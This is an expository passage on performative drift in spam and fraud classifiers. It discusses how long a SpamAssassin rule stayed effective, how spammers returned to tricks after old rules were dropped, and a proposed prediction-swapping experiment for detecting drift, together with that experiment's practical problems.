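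The history of one SpamAssassin rule suggests a slower response. According to jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), the rule matched about 17 per cent of the developers' spam collection and no legitimate mail. It appeared in SpamAssassin's public source code in May 2004 and in a released version that September. It stayed about equally effective for those four months and then declined slowly, but it still caught a good share of spam a year after it became public. The post suggests that many spammers used pirated software they couldn't update, or cared more about getting past the filters of large providers such as AOL. The rule was chosen to show that some rules last, so it may not be typical.

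Spammers may also return to old tricks. The 2009 version of SpamAssassin dropped 253 earlier rules, and in 2010 the 2007 version was the best detector for a growing share of spam. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have noticed the rules were gone, and propose combining old and new filters. Discarding outdated rules makes sense under ordinary drift, but an opponent can make them useful again.

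A better test, which neither SpamAssassin study ran, would be to write a set of new rules and hold back a random half of them for a few months. Both halves would target tricks that were equally popular. If spammers abandoned the blocked tricks faster than the others, they would be responding to the filter, and in Ortega and Legg's terms the environment would not be indifferent. The drawback is that the filter would miss some spam while half the rules were held back.

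Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a more general experiment:

1. Divide the inputs into groups, for example by the size of a payment, and give each group a fixed prediction regardless of what the model would predict.
2. Swap the groups' predictions after a set number of inputs, and keep swapping them at regular intervals.
3. Test whether each type of input becomes more or less common depending on the prediction it receives.

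In simulations where inputs became rarer after a particular prediction, as they would if people were evading a filter, the test detected strong effects in nearly every run and a weaker one in half the runs. It raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of the runs without any effect, although its nominal error rate was 1 per cent. A standard drift detector found performative drift in some simulations but couldn't distinguish it from intrinsic drift.

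The test has serious practical problems. The operator must misclassify some inputs on purpose, which could mean letting fraudulent payments through. The operator must also keep each prediction in place long enough for people to respond. When Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial performative drift to real credit-card records, the test failed at every strength of drift they tried, because only 0.17 per cent of the payments were fraudulent. They had not yet tried the test on a system in use, and they knew of no real data set in which anyone had detected performative drift.
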